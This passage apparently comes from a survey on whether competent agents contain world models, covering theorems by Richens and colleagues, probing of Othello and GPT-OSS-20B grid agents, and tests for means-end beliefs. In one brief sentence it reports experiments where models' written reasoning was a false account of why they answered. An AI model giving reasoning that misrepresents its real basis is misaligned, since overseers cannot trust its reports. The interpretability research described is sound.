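Suppose the door in the grid sticks, so that when the agent has the key and steps right from A, it gets through 70 per cent of the time and otherwise stays where it is. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can move up first and then get through the door at most $k$ times in five tries, or it can move down first and then get through more than $k$ times in five tries. The agent can't control how often the door sticks, so the best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, and its first move shows the observer which one it picked.

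| $k$ | Chance of getting through at most $k$ times | Chance of getting through more than $k$ times | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Down |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Down |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Down |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Up |

An optimal agent switches from down to up when $k$ reaches 4. The algorithm in the paper subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of tries, which gives 3.5/5, or 0.7. This is exactly right partly by luck, since an optimal agent would switch at the same point for any chance between about 0.69 and 0.87. More tries would narrow the range. The observer needs to see only the agent's first moves, not its attempts at the door.

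Each try uses two sub-goals, one for pushing at the door and one for the result. The first move is another, so five tries make a goal of depth 11. An agent that isn't optimal may take the worse alternative when the two are nearly as good as each other, which blurs the switching point. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is still limited. If $p$ is the true transition probability and $\hat{p}$ is the observer's estimate of it, then

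$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

If the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.10 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, which allow 25 tries. If its failure rate is 0.5, the limit rises only to about 0.14. An agent that succeeds 1 per cent as often as the best policy would have to handle goals of depth 5,001 to bring the limit back down to 0.10. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals.

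For rare events, the limit can be larger than the probability itself. If the probability is 0.01, the depth is 51 and the agent is optimal, the limit is about 0.02. An event this rare will most likely not happen in 25 tries, so an agent that believed it was impossible would make the same choices between these alternatives. The theorem therefore allows an agent to be highly competent without having learnt about events that happen one time in a hundred, even though some of them may matter a great deal to whoever supervises it.

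When the probabilities are exactly 0 or 1, the limit is zero. In the original grid, the door always opens for an agent with the key. An observer could therefore recover all 68 of the planner's predictions without error from any agent that met the definition and had some chance of success wherever success was possible. The observer would need only one try per prediction, because such an agent never picks an impossible alternative over a possible one.

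### Goals that end after one step

The formula gives no limit for agents that can handle only one sub-goal, since $n - 1$ is then zero. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that if an agent's goals all concern the very next step, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. For example, in a world where every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so whatever the agent chooses is compatible with any value of the probability that the observer wants to know.

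Such agents may still have something like means-end beliefs, even though Richens and colleagues conclude that they don't need a world model. If the goal is to be in the doorway at the next step, an optimal agent that has the key will step right from A. The observer can infer that stepping right is at least as likely as any other move to get it there, but not whether the chance is 1 per cent or 99. "Stepping right is the best way to get into the doorway" is closer to a means-end belief than a probability is. In a sense, any goal-conditioned policy can be written out as a list of which move serves which goal in which situation. The first theorem shows that if enough of that list is right, it determines what each action leads to.

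Neither theorem applies to the thirteen tables that can take the agent to any of the thirteen squares. The first doesn't cover them because each of their goals is a single sub-goal, to be on a certain square eventually, and the second doesn't because the agent has more than one step to get there. To meet the first theorem's requirements, an agent must handle sequences of sub-goals and choices between those sequences, as well as reach many destinations.

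### Recovering a model from twenty states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, and then used a simpler version of the algorithm to estimate the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

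| Steps of experience | Average error, goals of depth 10 | Average error, goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped a lot with the experienced agents but very little with those that had seen only 500 steps. Presumably most of the remaining error in the less experienced group came from the agents themselves, and no amount of querying could remove it.

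The agents failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to them. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, which is encouraging because no real agent is likely to meet a standard that covers every goal.

However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each one learnt an explicit model and used it to compare the alternatives. The algorithm was given only the agents' choices, but it was recovering a model that the researchers had designed the agents to have. The experiment shows that the method works when the theorem's assumptions fail. It doesn't show that a model-free network contains a model, and the only support for that claim is the proof.

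Applying the method to a larger system would also take many questions. Even this small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and the algorithm needs a series of choices for each. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work.

### A table that satisfies the theorem

Later papers cite this work under an earlier title, *General agents need world models*. The change from "need" to "contain" is an improvement, because "need" suggests that the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model. They haven't shown that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

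To see how large the difference is, suppose an engineer uses a table to choose correctly between the two alternatives at the sticking door when there are 25 tries. The table needs one row for each value of $k$ from 1 to 25. The first 17 rows contain "down" and the other eight contain "up". Anyone who knows what the rows are for can take the switching point, 18, subtract a half and divide by 25 to get 0.70, so the table encodes the chance that the door opens. A big enough table of goals and moves would satisfy the theorem's definition of a competent agent and encode every other transition probability too.

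But the machine never calculates or uses the figure 0.70. Given a goal, it looks up one row and makes the move written there, without using the other 24. So the table fails Davies's common-cause test, while a planner that stored 0.70 once and calculated all 25 choices from it would pass.

The theorem applies equally to the table and the planner, because it concerns only the policy in the strict sense, the mapping from observations and goals to actions. A policy encodes information if an observer could work it out from that mapping. A representation the policy uses is an internal state of the system that carries the information and helps produce the actions. Yetman's conditions require that the system itself can exploit the information, but in the sticking-door case only the observer can exploit the pattern in the table's rows.

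Nobody could build the full table. Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The grid's 18 situations and four moves allow more than $10^{65}$ different sequences of just three sub-goals, and a single goal can have any selection of these sequences as its alternatives. As with the possible layouts of walls, a real system would have to compress the problem. It might do so with a stored model and a search, but the theorem doesn't establish that it would. The proof uses only a small set of goals, and a table could easily cover the ones for the grid.

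### Wandering at random

Cifuentes extends the theorem in two directions, and the proofs reveal something odd about the goals it relies on.

The first extension covers agents that choose at random. The result still holds, with a larger limit on the error, as long as the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin for its first move at the sticking door would succeed half the time whatever the odds were, because exactly one of the two alternatives will turn out to be possible. It would always do at least half as well as an optimal agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the odds.

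The second extension covers agents that don't fully see which state they are in. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent moving at random would eventually reach the sticking door and keep returning to it until it had made all its tries. Apart from the first move, moving at random is as good a strategy as any. The agent only has to calculate correctly which alternative is more likely.

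The proof recovers a competent agent's grasp of the odds, which is part of a world model. An agent can have that without means-end beliefs, that is, without any view about which moves lead where it wants to go. Suppose a machine has the odds for the door, calculates which alternative to take, signals its choice with its first move and then wanders. It is optimal on every goal that the proof uses for the door, although it has no idea how to reach the door. The full definition of competence also includes goals that specify what must happen at the very next step. Wandering would fail at those, but the proof doesn't use them to recover the model.

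The result for agents that can't see also depends on describing the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the transition probabilities don't affect what the agent should do, so an observer can't recover them from its choices. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow agents might make the result false. Nobody yet knows how much of the world an observer could recover from an agent that sees only part of it and has goals about what it sees.

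Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough. Instead of counting successes, the observer can ask whether the agent would rather bet on the door opening several times in a row or on it sticking once. If the door opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row have probability 0.34 and sticking once has probability 0.30, so an optimal agent bets on the openings. Four openings in a row have probability only 0.24, so the agent then bets on the door sticking. From these two choices alone, the observer can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

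In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with the requirement to do well on average under uncertainty, and proves that an agent that meets it must have a world model and "belief-like memory". In this field, a belief is usually a set of probabilities for what the present situation is, which makes it a state belief. The result therefore doesn't by itself imply that the agent believes anything about means and ends.

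### How much an optimal policy reveals

Before Richens and colleagues, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby's theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret this policy as a model. But a deterministic policy can assign the same action to every state. In a corridor of five squares, an agent that always moves left will end up on the leftmost square wherever it started. This makes its position completely predictable, but it would be strange to call "always move left" a model of the corridor.

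It does contain some information about the corridor, however, and Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, show how to measure it. They object that the goals Richens and colleagues use seem unnatural, and ask what can be learnt from a policy that is optimal for one ordinary reward function. For an environment with $n$ states (in this paper $n$ isn't the depth of a goal) and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly

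$$I(X;\Pi) = n \log m \text{ bits},$$

where $X$ is the environment, $\Pi$ is its optimal policy and the logarithm is to base 2.

The corridor has five squares and two moves, so there are $2^5 = 32$ policies that always make the same move on the same square. The observer begins by treating every possible set of transition probabilities as equally likely. Each of the 32 policies is then best in an equal share of possible worlds, because swapping the effects of left and right on some squares turns a world where one policy is best into a world where another is. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out 31 of every 32 possible worlds, which is five bits of information. This holds however the agent adds up rewards over time, as long as the reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state.

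Five bits describe the corridor very incompletely, because its transition probabilities are real numbers and specifying them exactly would take infinitely many bits. Writing down the policy takes exactly five bits, one for each square. Every bit of an optimal policy is therefore about the environment, but a plain table can hold all of them. For this reason, Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model would take.

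The result also shows that the information comes from the policy together with the knowledge that the policy is competent, a point that is easy to miss in the work of Richens and colleagues. A stranger who reads "always move left" on a card learns nothing about the corridor until somebody adds that this is the best policy. Similarly, if a broken agent always moved up when offered the alternatives at the sticking door, the algorithm would produce a model in which the door hardly ever opens. An overseer can trust a recovered model only if they already know that the agent is competent, at least on the goals used to recover the model.

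### Models that may be false

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds, so the model it recovers describes the world as it is, whereas beliefs can be wrong. Leonard Savage (1972) and others have proved theorems that allow for mistaken beliefs. They show that if an agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways, the agent behaves as if it had particular beliefs and desires and chose whatever would best serve the desires if the beliefs were true. These are called representation theorems, although they don't show that anything inside the agent represents the beliefs.

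Richens and colleagues object that such theorems imply nothing about what the agent has learnt. We may be able to assign beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, which doesn't need a world model. The theorems also require more than real agents provide. Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all the actions, but a policy reveals only the top-ranked one.

We can combine the two approaches by assuming that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, whether or not the model is true. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm then recovers the agent's model, within the same limits. If the agent wrongly expects the sticking door to open 90 per cent of the time, the algorithm will recover 90 per cent from the switching point. This is much more like finding out what somebody believes. But it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what we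 wanted to find out about a trained network.

An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) concerns changes to the environment instead of the goal. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learnt a causal model, or a model of what causes what in its environment. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that an agent which keeps control of the outcome through all sorts of disturbances must have learnt how the world produces that outcome.

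Adapting to changed surroundings takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the door is unlocked. An agent in an unchanging grid can reach any goal by knowing that the two go together, without knowing which causes the other. But if someone smashes the lamp, the agent needs to know whether unlocking the door switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. Richens and colleagues argue formally that the transition probabilities are enough for planning towards any goal, but generally don't determine which of two things that change together is the cause.

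This result supports using contingency changes in behavioural experiments, since they are the kind of disturbance Richens and Everitt consider. An agent that passed enough of these tests would need to have information about causes. But a table could list the right policy for every disturbance in the set, just as it could list the right move for every goal, so this theorem also can't distinguish encoded information from a representation that the agent uses.

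### From the policy to its activations

Richens and colleagues think their result supports the search for world models inside networks. They argue that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. They also worry that some intervention tests used in this search risk circular reasoning.

This is true of the activations taken together, across all the goals someone might give the agent, but not necessarily of the activations at any one moment. To read 0.70 off the table for the sticking door, the observer had to compare the agent's answers to different goals, and a network might likewise handle those goals one at a time. While it works on the goal with $k = 10$, its activations only have to determine whether to move up or down. They may also contain the chance that the door opens, but a researcher would have to examine that particular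 network to find out.

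## Reading beliefs and plans from a network's activations

Researchers usually study a network's internals by training a probe on its activations. For the grid with the key and the door, they would run the network on many layouts, record the activations at each step, and label each recording with the property they want to read, such as whether the agent has the key. The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations. Its score is its accuracy on recordings it wasn't trained on.

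A good score shows that the activations carry information about the key, which is the first of Yetman's four conditions for representation. The other conditions concern what the network does with that information. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but a person who could only use the map to soak up spilled milk wouldn't be exploiting that information.

### When the probe does the work

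A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learnt weight, adds up the results for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. A non-linear probe is itself a small neural network, with at least one extra layer between the activations and the answer. In symbols, where $x$ is the list of activations, the two are typically

$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wx) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)).$$

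ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The extra layer lets the probe respond to combinations of facts, such as "the door is locked and the agent has no key".

Results from a more powerful probe are harder to interpret. If a network's activations preserved the whole picture of the grid, a large enough probe could learn to find the shortest route itself, and it would score well even if the network had never computed one.

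As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the same kind of probe on a task with meaningless labels. They studied ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from those numbers, choosing among 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. These tags don't reflect grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

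| Probe | Real tags (% correct) | Random tags (% correct) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes do almost equally well on the real tags, but the non-linear one is so good at memorising that its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Even a probe on an untrained version of the network scored 96.3 per cent on the real tags. A probe can get most tags right from the identity of the word alone.

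A researcher could do the same with the 108 layouts of the key-and-door grid by tossing a coin to label each layout "yes" or "no". If a probe scored 95 per cent on "the key is needed" and 90 per cent on the coin-toss labels, the probe would probably be recognising layouts.

Low selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, it means researchers can't tell what the probe has exploited. The check also has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. The random tags depend on the word, and the network represents the word, so success on the control task is partly due to the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes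 measuring how short a description of the labels can be when the activations are used to help produce it. A probe then scores worse if it has to be complex or needs many examples.

### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known success with probes concerns a state belief. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict legal next moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. The network received only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6". After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without any game that began with C5 was almost as accurate on games that began that way.

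Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained one. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time on the trained network and about 26 per cent on the untrained one. These probes were equally powerful in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network had learnt.

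The network turned out to store the board more simply than it had seemed to. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with 75 per cent with the old ones. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so a probe for colour has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do.

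Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. In 1,000 positions, they shifted the activations for one square from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The shift reduced the average number of errors from 2.7 to 0.1. The board representation therefore helps to produce the predictions, but other processes seem to contribute too, because from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did.

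A more demanding kind of state belief concerns things that an agent can't see. Lambrechts and colleagues (2022) studied recurrent agents, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and found that the memory tracks the correct probabilities over the hidden states of the environment. For example, suppose a signpost that is right 80 per cent of the time points left to a key. If left and right were equally likely beforehand, the correct probability that the key is on the left is 0.8. An agent whose memory tracks this probability has a good state belief about the key, but might still not represent what the key is for.

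The same is true of the Othello network. It was trained on random games and never rewarded for winning, so it had no chance to learn that a move was a way to win.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for plans as well as state beliefs in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a whole grid as text and asked for one move at a time. The model wrote out some reasoning before each move.

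Its moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7 per cent on grids 15 squares wide. They were optimal every time on open floors of any size and 66.6 per cent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

Some other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key was useless, and the agent fetched it in 17 per cent of runs. In those grids, 75 per cent of the agent's non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the agent picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs on these grids, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids without a key.

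Arghal and colleagues suggest that the useless key attracts the agent because training has associated keys with progress in games. But an association alone wouldn't explain why the agent left the key behind when it wasn't needed, as it did in 83 per cent of the runs without a door. The agent's success with the locked door is less impressive, because the prompt told it that if a door blocked its path, it should get the key first and then go to the door. The agent had to apply this instruction to each grid, but it didn't have to discover that the key was a way to the goal.

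### Maps that get blurrier after reasoning

The researchers ran their probes only on grids with a single goal and no key. They recorded activations at three of the model's layers, just before it began to reason and just after it finished. Given the activations and the coordinates of one square, a probe classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding (which filled out the smaller grids). Running the probe on every square produced a decoded map.

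The non-linear probe labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly overall, and 75.7 per cent on grids 11 squares wide. It found 83 to 99 per cent of the goals and 72 to 100 per cent of the agents, depending on grid size. But it also put "agent" and "goal" labels on several neighbouring squares. When the researchers took only the most likely square for each, that square was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids. The probe was worse at finding walls.

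Part of this score may come from the squares' coordinates rather than the activations. The example grids in the prompts have walls all the way round. If every grid does, a square's coordinates and the grid's size are enough to label 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid correctly. A control probe that received the coordinates with activations from a different grid would show how much they contribute to the score.

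The linear probe scored only 39.1 per cent, and Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model stores the map non-linearly. The low score doesn't establish this, because a linear probe simply adds a contribution from the activations to a contribution from the coordinates. For any one set of activations, it can therefore divide the grid into at most five blocks with straight edges, one for each label. It couldn't mark scattered walls, however the network stored them. The Othello researchers avoided this problem by learning separate weights for each square.

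After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to the activations carrying more information about the next move and less about the surroundings. This is plausible, since a model that has chosen its move doesn't need the map again until the next turn.

The researchers also tested whether the agent's moves made sense on its decoded map. At each step, they worked out the best moves from the agent's decoded position to the goal's decoded position. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's actual moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. This share ranged from 37.4 per cent in the densest mazes to 88.4 per cent on nearly open floors. Perhaps the agent made these mistakes because it was slightly wrong about where things were.

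However, when the goal is up and to the right and nothing is in the way, two of the four moves are optimal, so a random move would fit even a wrong map half the time. About 87 per cent of the agent's moves fitted the true grid, slightly more than fitted the decoded map. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted better than the true grid. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

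### Decoding up to ten moves

To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict up to ten of the agent's coming moves from activations recorded before the first move. They tested it on 300 other runs and measured how often it got the first move right, the first two right, and so on. The decoder made all its predictions at once, so it couldn't use one guess to help with the next. The researchers hoped this meant that any coherent sequence had to come from the model's activations.

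The best version of the decoder had two layers. Before the model reasoned, this decoder predicted the first move correctly in 41.5 per cent of runs, the first five in 7.3 per cent, the first six in 5.0 per cent and the first seven in 3.8 per cent. Random guessing among four moves would get the first move right 25 per cent of the time and the first five about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Random guessing is a very low bar, because an agent in a grid often keeps going the same way. Suppose it did so at two steps out of three. A decoder that read only the first move, with 41.5 per cent accuracy, and repeated that move ten times would then get these results:

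| Moves that must all be right | Two-layer decoder, before reasoning (%) | Random guessing (%) | Reading the first move and repeating it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5 | 25 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 0.006 | 3.6 |

Predicting all the moves at once doesn't prevent this, because every prediction draws on the same activations and can give the same direction. The figure of two steps in three is invented, and the match shows only that the reported scores could arise without any plan beyond the first move, not that the decoder worked this way. A better test would score only the moves at which the agent turned.

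The researchers also tried decoders with one and four layers. They argue that if the decoder were solving the grid itself, larger decoders should do consistently better, and the four-layer one didn't. This is reasonable evidence that the decoder wasn't solving the grid, but it doesn't rule out a decoder that repeats the first move, because that takes hardly any capacity.

After the model had reasoned, the two-layer decoder got the first move right in 66.5 per cent of runs. It did better than before reasoning on sequences of up to four moves, but worse on longer ones. A one-layer decoder got the first move right in 45.5 per cent of runs before reasoning and 50.6 per cent after. The decoders could also estimate how many moves the run would take, with a typical error of one move, though the average run was only about five moves long. These results fit the changes in the map. Reasoning seems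 to make the next move easier to decode and more distant moves harder.

### What a means-end probe would have to read

Decoding a network's next move doesn't show that the network believes the move is a way to reach the goal. Anyone can read "left" off the table of seventeen rows, which has no such belief, and even a decoded sequence of seven moves could be a memorised routine.

To find out whether a probe reads a means-end belief, a researcher needs cases in which the usefulness of an action varies while other things stay the same. In the grid with the key and the door, a goal-conditioned policy could face these four cases, each starting at A without the key:

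| Layout | Goal | First move | Does the agent pick up the key? | Does having the key help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door locked | G | Left | Yes | Yes |
| Door locked | The square to the left of A | Left | No | No |
| Door unlocked | G | Right | No | No |
| Wall in place of the door, and the only way out leads through the key's corner | G | Left | Yes | No |

A decoder of the next move would give the same output for the first two cases, because only the goal differs. A decoder of the goal would give the same output for the first and third, which have the same goal but different routes. In the last case, the agent goes to the same corner on the way to the same goal, but it ends up with the key only because the key was on its path. A probe for "the agent will soon have the key" would fail there, but a probe for "the key is a way to the goal" should not.

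These contrasts still leave a serious problem, because the probe might work out whether the key helps even if the network never did. In all four cases, the key helps exactly when the door is locked and the goal is on the right, so the probe could read these two facts separately and combine them itself. Mazes would make that harder for the probe. If a probe too simple to trace a route can still tell whether the key is needed in mazes where that takes a lot of tracing, the network has probably done the tracing.

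Researchers can adapt control tasks to this purpose. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar difficulty, because its probes could have scored well just by detecting an activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls therefore shuffled the true labels among activations from the same position. For the key, a researcher could shuffle the labels among runs with the same goal and the same next move. A probe that detected only the goal and the move would score no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

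The agent's mistakes would be even more informative. Suppose a researcher trained the probe on runs in which GPT-OSS-20B handled the key correctly, then applied it to the grids without a door. If the probe classified the key as needed only in the 17 per cent of runs where the agent fetched the useless key, the probe would be tracking something about the agent and not just the layout. If it classified the key as not needed in every run, then either the agent fetches useless keys for some other reason or the probe is detecting facts about the grid.

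With a language model, a probe might also just detect a sentence in the prompt, such as the instruction to get the key first. To rule this out, the researcher could train the probe on grids where the prompt explains the key and test it on grids where the agent has to find out what the key does by trying.

### Standards for calling it a belief

If a probe passed all these tests, we could still ask whether what it reads is a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling it one, each a matter of degree.

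*Accuracy* means the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise they couldn't help explain why the model succeeds. *Coherence* means the beliefs should fit together. For example, a model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France". *Uniformity* means the same decoding method should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means the model should rely on the representation the way an agent relies on a belief.

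Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe reads beliefs, because other properties go along with truth. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that another team had trained to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The probes scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent when the statements included negations such as "Penguins cannot fly", even when they had some training on other negated sentences. They must have been detecting something that usually accompanies truth in simple statements. Coherence isn't enough either, since a probe that tracks what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

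To explain what it means for a model to use a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an experiment on what is in effect a means-end belief. A user is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A language model recommends the umbrella. The researcher then alters the model's activations so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers some protection, that is evidence that it was using the belief. If it recommends the apple, we might suspect that the change simply damaged the model.

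The maps decoded from GPT-OSS-20B meet these standards only in part. They are roughly accurate about the agent and the goal, but less accurate than they should be, given that the whole grid is in the prompt. They aren't very coherent, because they often place the agent on several squares at once. This might reflect real uncertainty in the model, but the probe also labels each square separately, so nothing forces it to place the agent only once. The maps are fairly uniform within a narrow range, since one probe worked for all five grid sizes and was about as accurate as specialised probes on the larger grids.

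The evidence that the model uses what the probes read is weak. In a preliminary experiment on small grids, Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, to see whether the model would choose the move that suited the other grid. Copying at one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even where the probes had read the map. Copying at every layer always changed it, but when the copied activations are those for the text of the grid, this is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. Researchers have had more success changing the plans of networks that play Sokoban and chess.

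A simple test of the decoded plans' coherence would be to check whether the decoded moves lead from the agent's decoded position to the goal's decoded position. If they did so even when both positions were wrong, the moves and the goal would be connected inside the model, which is closer to a means-end belief than either is alone.

### Reading the attitude as well as the content

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the door is locked or wanting to be at G. He would like researchers to be able to produce a "thought log" for any system, and the chess log described earlier is an entry from one. The log has to record whole propositions, because a network in which "key", "door" and "goal" are all active might be representing that the key opens the way to the goal, or that it doesn't.

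Probes have had some success at reading propositions. Chalmers describes one that read from a language model's activations whether a key was in a chest in a short story the model had been given. Another method finds the names and countries in a text and then which of them the model has linked, so it can read "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each person and country. A means-end probe could similarly find an action and an outcome, then test whether the network links them as means and end. It would also have to tell which is the means, because the key is a means to the goal and not the reverse.

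Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Training a probe requires correct labels, which can come from the world when the probe is for a belief about the world's state, but nobody has a similar list of a network's goals. Chalmers concludes that probing works for belief-like attitudes but doesn't obviously extend to goals and other attitudes.

The label "goal" in the decoded maps illustrates the problem. It marks the position of the letter G in the grid, which a model told to avoid G would also need to represent. If the probe gave the same reading after that instruction, it would be reading a state belief about G, not a desire to reach it. The decoded moves are ambiguous too. The researchers trained the decoder on the agent's later moves, so a correct reading of "left" could come from an intention to move left, a prediction that the agent will move left, or, in a language model, just preparation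 to write the word "LEFT".

An agent can also hold means-end beliefs about actions it will never take. The agent in the grid may already have the key and still believe that going back to the corner is a way to get it. A decoder trained only on the moves an agent makes can't find such beliefs. A researcher would have to examine routes the agent rejected, and find cases in which it believed a route was possible but worse than the one it chose.

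Decoding can still be useful even though GPT-OSS-20B also wrote its reasoning in English. Chalmers says such text is already in the form of propositions and can include goals and probabilities. But he cites experiments in which models' written reasoning was a false account of why they had answered as they did, and it is also likely to leave a good deal out.

### When a probe finds nothing

A careful search for a means-end belief might fail because the network doesn't have one, but there are other possible explanations, such as the researcher using the wrong labels. A researcher who tried only linear probes for "black" and "white" would have concluded that the Othello network had no simple representation of the board, when it had an almost perfect one in terms of "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a network might represent how much closer the key brings it to the goal without representing the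 key as "needed" or "not needed".

The decoder might also have been reading the wrong activations. By the time GPT-OSS-20B has finished reasoning, its choice of move is practically certain, so its activations must contain the information that determines the move. Yet the decoder got the move wrong in about a third of the runs. It read only a few positions in the text and one layer at a time, while the model could draw on all of its earlier reasoning.

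A belief needn't be active. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which in a network would be in the activations, from dispositional ones, which would be in the weights. A person still believes that Paris is the capital of France while asleep. Similarly, a network's weights could make it fetch keys whenever they are useful, and let it apply the same knowledge to other tasks, without any activation at a given step representing that keys are useful. Such a network might pass the common-cause test for tacit knowledge even if every probe on its activations failed to find the belief.

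A probe's failure is more informative when other explanations for it have been ruled out. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a linear probe recovered little, scoring 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers. A non-linear probe did slightly worse, scoring 0.525 and 0.517, so the failure wasn't due to using a linear probe. A failure is also more informative if the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, can read something of similar difficulty from the same activations. Suppose probes could read where the key was, whether the door was locked and which square was the goal, but a wide search with several sets of labels found nothing about whether the key was needed. It would then be reasonable to doubt that the network explicitly represents whether the key is needed.

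Even then, the network could be competent. The agent with three rules succeeds in every layout of the grid. We could easily read its beliefs about the state of the grid with a probe, but we would find no sign that it represents the key as a means to anything.

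## Changing a network's internal plan to see whether its action follows

A probe can detect a plan that the network never uses, or rely on something that is only correlated with the plan. In the grid with the key and the door, a probe for "the key is needed" might just be detecting that the door is locked.

Researchers therefore change the activations and watch what the agent does. To test "the key is needed", a researcher could train a linear probe to detect it and take the weights the probe has learnt for "yes", one for each activation. The researcher then runs the network on a layout with an unlocked door, adds those weights to the activations at every step, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the network uses these activations to represent that the key is needed, the agent should detour to the corner.

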